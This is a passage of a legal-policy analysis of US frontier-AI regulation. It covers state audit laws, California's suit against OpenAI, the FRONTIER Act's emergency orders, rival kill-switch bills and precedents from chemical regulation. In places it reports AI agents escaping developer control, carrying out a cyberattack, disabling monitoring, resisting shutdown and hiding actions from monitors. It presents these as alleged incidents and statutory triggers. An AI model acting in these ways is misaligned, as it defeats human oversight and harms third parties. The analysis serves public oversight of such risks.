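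An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors removed the requirement to meet opponents' concerns (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Two other California bills dealt with evaluators. SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies to certify models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow conduct rules. Neither had become law by the end of 2025. Virginia also considered licensing verifiers but settled for a study, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

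The Illinois report may reach officials with redactions. The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the developer 30 days to publish the report and lets it first redact trade secrets and details that could harm security. The Attorney General can ask for access, but the text allows redactions in that copy too. The redacted passages may well be the ones that prove a violation. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards, so the Attorney General could try to obtain it by subpoena or in a lawsuit.

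### Skipping the audit and failing it

SB 315 penalises a developer that has no audit, and separately penalises one that breaks its own framework. The first violation is easy to prove because the Attorney General only has to show that no independent auditor audited the developer that year, without assessing whether the model is safe.

An unfavorable audit report is not itself a violation. If the auditor writes that the developer released three models without promised tests, the Attorney General still has to prove those failures in court. The report shows where to look and may be good evidence, but the developer can dispute any of its findings.

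The penalties could encourage a developer to skip the audit. Suppose the three untested releases count as one first violation and two later ones. The developer could owe up to $7 million if an audit revealed them, but up to $1 million for refusing an audit in the first year. The Attorney General could still sue over the releases, but would have to learn of them some other way. A sensible rule would make the penalty for refusal at least as large as the penalties an audit could plausibly lead to. For a developer that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine for a company of that size is €15 million.

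The auditor can also check only whether a developer has followed the Act and its own framework, and Illinois does not set a level of danger that the framework must treat as unacceptable. None of the three laws authorizes an official to order a dangerous model off the market.

A Massachusetts bill, S.3224, would go further by requiring a yearly audit and an independent evaluation of the models for each category of catastrophic risk. Developers would need those evaluations every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic supports the idea, but Google and OpenAI oppose it, and OpenAI wrote to legislators in August 2026 that the state should copy Illinois instead, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which cites an article in *The Information*.

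The provision is part of a wider economic development bill, which in September was before a conference committee that reconciles the two chambers' versions. The current legislature ends on 5 January 2027, and if the bill has not passed by then, it has to start again. A four-month cycle suits the pace of new models much better than a yearly one. It would also produce many findings about danger, and the state would still need a rule on what must happen when an evaluator reports a serious one.

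### California's suit against OpenAI

The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, and California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53. The public may learn little about an open case. Fortune reported that California's justice department would not confirm or deny that it was investigating the Midas Project's complaint.

The largest state case over frontier safety relies on older law. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days.

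The deception claim follows the route described above. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta argues that the company's safety promises were therefore misleading. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

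SB 53 was probably a poor tool for this incident. Its definition of a reportable "critical safety incident" mostly requires death, injury or an actual catastrophe, and the hackers took five customer datasets. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but whether this incident qualified would be open to argument. OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

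The Unfair Competition Law also lets a judge order a company to change its practices. Its penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so if the court counted 80 incidents against both OpenAI defendants, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count misleading communications instead, and in 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for the many it had made in marketing pelvic mesh.

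The nuisance claim is more ambitious because it does not depend on a broken promise. Bonta has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. California courts have accepted this argument against companies that promoted lead paint while knowing its dangers, but that paint was already in thousands of homes, whereas the state's case here relies heavily on what rogue agents might do to power grids and hospitals. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes these fears from the complaint. If a judge accepts the state's argument, an evaluator's finding about a dangerous capability could support an order even where the developer has kept every promise. I expect the deception claim to do better.

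Other states have sued over harm to ChatGPT's users; Boone counts at least eight. Florida's suit, filed on 1 June, seeks up to $10,000 per violation and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe.

Bonta's evidence comes largely from OpenAI. He cites the company's admissions to investigators and its own reports that its agents had managed to disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers' lawyers may conclude that it is safer to investigate or publish less. A compulsory outside audit would make it harder for developers to investigate less, but no state will require one until 2028.

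## The United States: emergency orders proposed in Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the Secretary of Commerce order a dangerous model off the market, which none of the three state laws allows. Its House sponsors drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

The FRONTIER Act has made slow progress since its sponsors introduced it in July. After the Hugging Face hack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared a committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In late October, the FRONTIER Act was still the main AI safety bill before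 Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). If it has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

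- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- escaping the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is also an AI model of this kind. Because of this exclusion, it would matter in the hypothetical trial whether the novices without the model could search the internet. If they could, the other group's extra successes suggest that the model gave help beyond what is public. If they worked from memory, the developer will argue that a search engine would have helped just as much.

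The bill also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours. Its definition, unlike California's, includes any loss of control of a model, even if no one is hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack. Members of the public can also report incidents, so an unlicensed evaluator could report an escape it learned of, but not a worrying test score alone, since that doesn't count as an incident.

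### From the evaluator's report to the Secretary

When one of the six-monthly reports by an independent verification organisation (IVO) identifies a weakness, it starts an exchange with fixed deadlines:

1. The IVO sends the report, with any corrections it recommends, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do.
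3. Within another 7 days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion.

An IVO must send a supplemental report when new information undermines an earlier one, and this report follows a faster version of the process. It must address whether the problem poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer and the IVO then each have seven days to respond, and the Under Secretary must have the result within 21 days of the developer receiving the report.

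If the IVO determines that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The 72 hours run from the IVO's own determination, so an IVO that fears losing its client can delay the referral by continuing to study the problem. Section 10A's reporting rule for auditors has the same weakness.

The bill would not require the Secretary to answer a referral, decide by a deadline, or explain inaction. Congress would receive regular reports on the orders the Secretary issued, but not on the referrals the Secretary declined. State attorneys general could sign up to receive referrals, so some officials outside Washington would at least know about them. Congress could fix this by requiring a written answer to each referral within, say, five days.

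The government also needs people to read the reports. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and put it in charge of the scheme, according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research group. The FRONTIER Act assigns the work to the Under Secretary but authorises no comparable funding. The only fees it creates are for running a register of developers.

### The emergency order

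Section 8 lets the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power covers every developer of a frontier model, including those too small to need an IVO, and the Secretary can act on evidence from any source.

An order can apply only to particular users, purposes or means of access, or only while a particular safeguard is missing, instead of shutting down the whole model. In the hypothetical case, the Secretary might forbid answers on the hazardous subject until the developer installs stronger filters. An order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the imminent risk.

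The bill also addresses developers that respond to an order by replacing the model. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models that the developer trains substantially on the original's outputs or weights. The developer could still release an unrelated model, but the Secretary could amend the order to add it.

Suppose the evaluator in the hypothetical case is a licensed IVO, the developer is very large, and the IVO reaches its conclusion on 1 March. The case could then run as follows:

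| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The IVO determines that the risk is imminent |
| 3 | 4 March | Last day for the referral |
| 5 | 6 March | The Secretary serves a provisional order (the bill sets no deadline for this) |
| 15 | 16 March | Last day for the developer to request a hearing, 10 days after service |
| 45 | 15 April | Last day for the Secretary's decision, 30 days after that request |
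| 48 | 18 April | The Secretary issues a final order |
| 50 | 20 April | Without a final order, the provisional order would have lapsed, 45 days after service; the developer sues |
| 60 | 30 April | Last day for the court to set a schedule |
| 138 | 17 July | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it for up to 90 days |

A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing the order, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the risk leaves no time. In that case, the Secretary must explain the urgency in writing and give the developer a chance to fix the problem soon after issuing the order.

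The deadlines leave the Secretary little time. In the example, the Secretary has only five days between the last date for the decision and the end of the provisional order. A developer can shorten the process by asking for a hearing at once, because the provisional order lapses seven days after the hearing decision or at the 45-day limit, whichever comes first. If the Secretary has not decided by then, the order lapses with no final order to replace it. The Secretary can issue another provisional order only on materially different facts.

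At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer all the information the order is based on. The bill does not define "adequate". The Secretary may appoint a hearing officer, who could come from the Commerce Department.

For the final order, the Secretary must write down the facts and the main reasons for finding an imminent catastrophic risk. In the hypothetical case, the Secretary would have to explain why success on the harmless stand-in implies danger in the real task, and why the developer's existing filters do not solve the problem. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. A developer that has since fixed its filters can ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

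A developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court can set the order aside if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Before the final order, the courts can hear only constitutional claims. If the Secretary never issues a final order, a developer could lose up to 45 days of sales without any judge checking the evidence.

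Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. That maximum is more than the daily revenue of a very large developer at the bottom of the bill's revenue range, which earns about $4.6 million a day. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could also face a $1 million fine and ten years in prison.

### Gaps in the text

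The emergency power depends heavily on the word "imminent", which the bill defines poorly. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself a risk of future harm. Read literally, the definition covers any such risk that exists now or will soon, even if the harm is years away. Any model on sale today with a material risk of helping someone build a weapon would qualify, so the word "imminent" would barely limit the power.

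A developer would argue for a narrower reading, under which the catastrophe itself must be close. It could note that Congress called these "emergency orders" and required more than an ordinary catastrophic risk. The hypothetical trial would probably fail that test, since it gives no sign that anyone is planning an attack. IVOs would face the same uncertainty with only 72 hours to make a referral. They might have to refer many serious safeguard failures under the literal reading but hardly any under the narrow one. Congress should specify whether the harm must be near or whether it is enough that waiting for the ordinary process would be unsafe.

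When the risk is not imminent, the bill relies mostly on penalties for procedural failures. A very large developer can owe $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or missing the deadline to reply. But the text does not itself require the developer to make the IVO's corrections. A developer could reply on time that it plans to do nothing, receive an opinion that this is inadequate, and forward that opinion to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary could then order another assessment, which might confirm that the developer had not made the corrections.

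Regulations might close this gap in one of two ways. Section 3(c)(4) requires the Under Secretary to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This could mean that developers must take corrective action, but the provision is in a list of rules for overseeing IVOs, and the mention of licences suggests that the IVOs must take it. The bill's penalty clauses do not clearly cover a developer that breaks such a rule.

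The safer way is to use the developer's own safety framework. Section 4(a) requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, and section 3(b) lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for their contents. The Under Secretary could require each framework to include a promise to make an IVO's recommended corrections or adopt something equally effective. Breaking that promise would violate section 4, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance. A developer might object that this hands government power to a private evaluator, so the promise should let the developer take a disputed recommendation to the Under Secretary.

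The list of penalties in section 5 appears to contain a mistake. It covers violations of subsection (k), which only lets state attorneys general sign up for reports and imposes no duty on the developer. It leaves out subsection (l), on keeping records, and subsection (n), on giving officials the full report when they ask. The Attorney General could still seek a court order for the records, but that would be little use if the developer had destroyed them.

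Section 8 also gives the Secretary a reason not to publish testing methods. Before making a final finding, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment that applies any published methods relevant to the finding, but no assessment is necessary if the Secretary has published none. The bill should require the Secretary to publish methods, because developers and IVOs need to know in advance how the government will judge a result.

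### Rival proposals

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Senate negotiators have discussed another, and the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, reached the House on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. They differ mainly in who decides and when a judge becomes involved:

| | Who can stop a model | What justifies it | When a court examines the evidence |
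|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | After a final order, if the developer sues |
| Anthropic draft | Federal court, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk of similar size | Before any order |
| Senate draft | The government, details unsettled | Model judged unsafe | After the decision, if the developer sues |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | An incident outside testing | After the order, if the developer sues within 60 days |

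Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent risks to it within 72 hours. Stanciuc notes that the draft bans developers from making an evaluator's pay depend on the result, while the FRONTIER Act has no such ban for IVOs. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the draft also has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

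Hashim still considers it the much weaker bill. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, Commerce would have to make a detailed case to a court, separate from the evaluator's. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator.

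The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", points out that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model available. His complaint seems fair. A judge would probably consider that danger anyway, because it is the reason for the case, but the developer could argue that Congress wanted the harms it listed to count for more.

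In reply, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He also suggested that future proposals would address some of the other problems. His reply leaves open whether Anthropic would drop the requirement to go to court first, which affects dangerous models more directly.

A serious argument for that requirement is that an official who can stop a company's main product may use the power to punish the company. Anthropic has reason to worry about this after its dispute with the Defense Department. In June 2026, Commerce also used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans, until 1 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan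 bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. A developer may not recover the customers it loses during a suspension, even if it later wins in court.

Section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act addresses the same fear. It would bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's own procedure. If officials instead imposed export controls and cited foreign policy, the section would protect the developer only if it could prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their real motive.

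Getting a judge's approval does not have to be slow. Federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and the order can last up to 14 days. Expertise is the bigger difficulty, because a judge who gives no weight to Commerce's assessment would have to choose between two sets of experts on a subject the judge may never have studied. The evaluator's expert would probably also have to satisfy Rule 702, the federal courts' test for expert evidence, before the government could stop the model for long.

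A compromise would let the Secretary's provisional order take effect immediately but lapse after 14 days unless a judge found that the evidence justified keeping it. The public would be protected while the judge considered the evidence, and the developer would wait two weeks, rather than more than six weeks, for an independent check. The judge could give weight to the technical assessment without having to accept it.

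### The Senate talks and the kill switch bill

The Senate proposal would add a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*).

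When the danger is not imminent, a duty of care would give evaluators' findings more force than the FRONTIER Act does. Suppose an IVO tells a developer that its filters are weak and recommends an affordable fix, and the developer ignores it. The developer may have broken no rule under the FRONTIER Act, but under a duty of care, the IVO's report would show that the developer knew about the danger and had a way to reduce it. The developer could still argue that the recommendation was wrong or that its own solution was better, and much would depend on how the bill defined "reasonable".

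The negotiators had published no text when Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*) described the proposal on 14 September. President Trump said that day that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign a bill with new rules. By 29 September the talks had stalled. The Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, Ted Cruz, said there was no bipartisan agreement and any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The committee's top Democrat, Maria Cantwell, later released a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She had earlier called for experts at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models.

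The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would give evaluators much less to do. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to shut a system down, or to take a milder step, after a "covered incident." Such incidents include a model interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

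The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Developers might otherwise avoid difficult tests, since a bad result could shut them down. But if evaluators discovered in a test that a model resists shutdown, the Secretary could not use this power until the same thing happened in real use. The exclusion would also complicate a case like the Hugging Face hack, which began during an evaluation. The government could argue that the test ended when the models escaped, while the developer could argue that it was still under way because the models were trying to complete it.

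After an order, the developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The developer can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. A developer that disobeys could owe up to $20 million a day. The order has no automatic end date. A requirement that a developer under an order preserve the model's weights and operating records would be worth adding to the FRONTIER Act, so that an evaluator could later test the same version that caused the incident.

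### What would happen to the state audit laws

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would pre-empt some state laws by barring states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The ban would cover Illinois's yearly audit and the audits and four-monthly evaluations in the Massachusetts bill. Hashim expects it to cover the California and New York laws as well. Because the ban applies to enforcing laws as well as adopting them, Illinois would have only a weak argument that a duty it created in 2026 is not "new".

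States could keep general laws that do not target AI developers, so California's suit against OpenAI, which relies on consumer protection and public nuisance law, should survive. If the court ordered OpenAI to hire outside auditors, the company might still object, arguing that the order would regulate a subject Congress had reserved. State attorneys general who sign up could also sue for some of the bill's penalties.

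In some respects the federal audit would be stronger than the one it would replace. It would cover developers that spend heavily on AI but earn too little to meet the Illinois revenue threshold. A developer that skipped the federal audit could owe $1 million for each day of delay, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. An auditor's finding that the developer broke its own framework would be evidence of a federal violation, which would carry daily penalties.

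The override would take effect before the federal rules, however. Section 9 has no delayed start date, so it would apply from the day the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. The duty to hire an IVO would begin up to a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client, and would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence. For much of the first year, states could not enforce their transparency laws and the main federal duties would not yet apply. Congress could avoid this gap by letting each state duty continue until its federal replacement took effect.

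Supporters of pre-emption want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains. This is reasonable, because three similar audits of the same framework would take up scarce auditors' time and reveal little more than one. But a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged senators in September to make federal rules a minimum and let states go further. It also wanted mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government instead of the companies.

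The June forerunner of the FRONTIER Act would have limited pre-emption to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill has no expiry date. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said of Anthropic's draft that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that can change over time, and the same point applies to the July bill.

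The Under Secretary can raise the FRONTIER Act's coverage thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but cannot lower them. The Act's ban on state rules protects every AI developer, however small. If a company learned to train a dangerous model with slightly less than 10²⁶ calculations, the federal duties and the emergency power would not apply to it, and no state could require it to have an audit. Congress could close that gap by overriding state law only for developers that the federal rules cover.

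## How much proof a binding decision needs

Even where a law lets an official restrict a model, the developer can argue that the evidence is too weak. Whether that argument succeeds depends on the answers to three questions:

- How likely must a fact be before the authority may act on it? This is the standard of proof.
- How large must the risk be? The legal trigger sets this.
- How closely will a court examine the decision afterwards? This is the standard of review.

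The likelihood that a risk exists is different from its size, though people often confuse the two. An official could be 90% sure that one chemical gives cancer to one worker in a million, and 30% sure that another gives cancer to one worker in ten. The evidence against the first chemical is much stronger, but the second deserves more attention. If the law required the official to be more than 50% sure of a chemical's effect, only the first would meet the standard.

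### Standards of proof and review

The usual standard of proof in American civil cases is a preponderance of the evidence, which means a claim must be more likely true than not. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the same standard applies to formal agency hearings unless Congress chooses another.

The hypothetical trial would probably meet this standard on the narrow question of whether the model helps novices. If an official started with no view about either group's success rate, the 14 successes against 6 would imply a roughly 98% chance that the model helps, assuming a sound trial. The trial's p-value of 0.07 on Fisher's test is not the probability that the model makes no difference. But an order normally also requires the conclusion that this help creates a large enough danger to the public, and the trial offers much less evidence of that.

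Under the substantial evidence standard, a court reviewing the order asks whether a reasonable person could have reached the agency's conclusion from the whole record, including the evidence against it. Two opposite conclusions can both meet this standard. Under the arbitrary and capricious standard, the court asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and rationally explained its choice. Under either standard, the court does not usually ask whether it would have made the same decision.

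Judges disagree about whether these standards differ. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, treats substantial evidence as stricter. The D.C. Circuit, its counterpart in Washington, held in 1984 that both require the same amount of factual support. Appeals over the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would go to the D.C. Circuit, so the bill's use of the arbitrary and capricious standard may help the government less than it appears to.

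| Decision | How sure the authority must be | How large the risk must be | What the court looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace limit on a toxic chemical | More likely than not, in the view of three Supreme Court justices | Significant | Substantial evidence |
| US limit on a fuel additive (1970 law) | Not specified | Enough to "endanger" health | Arbitrary or capricious reasoning |
| US ban on a chemical | Not specified | Unreasonable | Substantial evidence |
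| EU order to reduce an AI model's risk | "Serious and substantiated concern" | Systemic | A manifest (obvious) error |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | "Adequate evidence" | Imminent and catastrophic | Arbitrary or capricious reasoning |

Chemical regulators have litigated the meaning of these phrases for fifty years, and their cases are the best guide to how judges would interpret similar words in an AI law.

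### Lead in petrol

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let EPA restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 EPA told refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon.

Manufacturers accepted that lead is toxic at high concentrations, that the body can absorb it from the air, and that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old paint. Once lead is in the blood, its source makes no difference, so EPA could not isolate the harm that petrol caused. The manufacturers argued that EPA had to prove actual harm from petrol alone.

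In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's rule on lead in petrol by five votes to four, after a three-judge panel had ruled against the agency by two to one. The majority reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town even if it never arrives. EPA could therefore act on a "significant risk of harm" before the harm occurred, and could consider how petrol added to lead from other sources. The agency had published three successive health documents and invited comments on its proposals. The last document discussed the studies on both sides, which probably helped persuade the majority that the decision was rational.

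Later evidence supported EPA. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that average lead levels in Americans' blood had fallen by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the fall in leaded petrol use.

Dangerous help from an AI model adds to what people can get elsewhere, from textbooks, search engines and other models. The FRONTIER Act covers models that "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, so the Secretary of Commerce would not have to show that the model was the only cause. But the Secretary could not count on the "great deference" that the *Ethyl* majority gave EPA's reading of its statute, because the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges would still defer more to an agency on scientific facts.

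### Benzene at work

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit for benzene, an industrial chemical, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. It had good evidence that high exposures caused leukaemia. Workers at two Ohio factories, for instance, had at least five times the expected number of cases. A report to OSHA had mistakenly put their exposures at no more than about 15 parts per million.

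The lead opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980) called the evidence of harm from benzene at 10 parts per million "sketchy at best". OSHA had relied on a general policy for chemicals that cause cancer, which assumed that no exposure was safe unless industry proved otherwise and set the lowest limit that companies could feasibly meet. The new limit would have required companies to spend about $266 million on equipment and would have reduced the exposure of 35,000 workers.

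The Court struck down the limit by five votes to four. Four of the five justices in the majority held that OSHA first had to find a significant risk at the existing limit. Only three of those four joined the part of the lead opinion that required OSHA to show that the risk was more likely than not. The fifth, William Rehnquist, objected that Congress had given OSHA too much power.

The lead opinion did not require OSHA to establish an exact probability or scientific certainty, and it allowed the agency to use cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant, but a reasonable person could see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour.

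OSHA might have won with evidence from industry. An industry witness estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is up to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, close to the lead opinion's example of a significant risk. But OSHA did not clearly argue that two deaths were enough to be significant, or that the true number was higher. It said it had to choose the most protective limit because no exposure was safe. In 1987 it issued the same limit again, this time with risk estimates.

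In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that OSHA did not have to weigh costs against benefits once it had found a significant risk and a feasible way to reduce it.

An AI authority would repeat OSHA's mistake if it assumed that every model with some dangerous capability was too dangerous to sell. It needs a rough estimate of how dangerous the particular model is with its actual safeguards. The estimate can be cautious, as long as officials explain their assumptions.

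### The asbestos ban

EPA had much stronger evidence of danger when it banned most asbestos products in 1989. It had worked on the rule for ten years, and its expert panel had reviewed more than 100 studies. EPA estimated that the ban would save 148 lives, after discounting lives saved in later years, at a cost of $450–800 million. That is about $3–5.4 million per life.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit accepted that asbestos causes cancer but set aside EPA's ban on it. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. EPA had compared a complete ban with taking no further action, but it had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save, or what they would cost.

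The court found several other problems. EPA revealed one of its main methods for estimating exposure only after the public hearings had ended, so nobody could challenge it in time. It also refused to assess the dangers of the materials that would replace asbestos, some of which were known to cause cancer. Finally, it counted benefits only until 2000. The ban on asbestos pipe would save about three lives by then, at $43–76 million each. EPA replied that the ban would save more lives later, but it had not estimated how many. The court held that unquantified benefits can decide a close case but cannot justify unlimited costs.

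The defeat led EPA to stop using TSCA to seek bans on chemicals, as Rothschild (2024) recounts, and many people came to regard the law as a dead letter.

An AI authority could lose in a similar way if it proved a model was dangerous but ordered it off the market without considering whether a filter would be enough. The FRONTIER Act has no "least burdensome" rule, but a judge could still find it arbitrary to ignore an obvious alternative. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would also have to consider such alternatives.

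### What Congress changed in 2016

Congress amended TSCA in 2016. EPA must now decide without considering cost whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, then consider cost when it chooses the restriction. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement but kept substantial evidence review. It also required EPA to propose a rule within one year of finding an unreasonable risk and finish it within two.

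EPA used the new process to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported, in March 2024. Industry groups challenged the ban in the Fifth Circuit, arguing that EPA had assumed the worst about exposure and so lacked substantial evidence. They dropped that argument in May 2026, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Industry Petitioners’ Notice of Withdrawal of Issue* (2026).

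At the hearing on 1 June, the judges asked both industry and health groups for evidence that the rule had injured them enough to give them a right to sue (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Seeks Standing Evidence in EPA's Asbestos Case*, 2026). According to ADAO (2026), a campaign group that wants a stricter rule, the government's lawyer told the judges that if EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ever ban a chemical. The court had not ruled by the end of June.

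Courts can also use the substantial evidence standard to reject an agency's decision not to act. In May 2026 the federal appeals court in San Francisco sent back a rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant, because EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving some sources of exposure unregulated. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) calls this the first court decision on a restriction made under a process Congress created ten years earlier. It also reports that by mid-year EPA had finished only one of the eleven risk evaluations due in 2026 under a court-approved settlement. If an AI evaluation took that long, the developer would have replaced the model several times before it was finished.

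An agency can act more easily when the law requires less proof. CERCLA, for example, lets EPA designate a substance as hazardous if its release "may present substantial danger". In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's designation of two long-lasting industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS as CERCLA Hazardous Substances*.

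### From a pesticide test to a failed order

PFOA, one of a large family of chemicals called PFAS, was also involved in a case that began with an outsider's test and ended with the loss of a binding order.

1. The test. In 2020 the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) arranged tests of a common pesticide, Anvil 10+10, which found high levels of PFAS.
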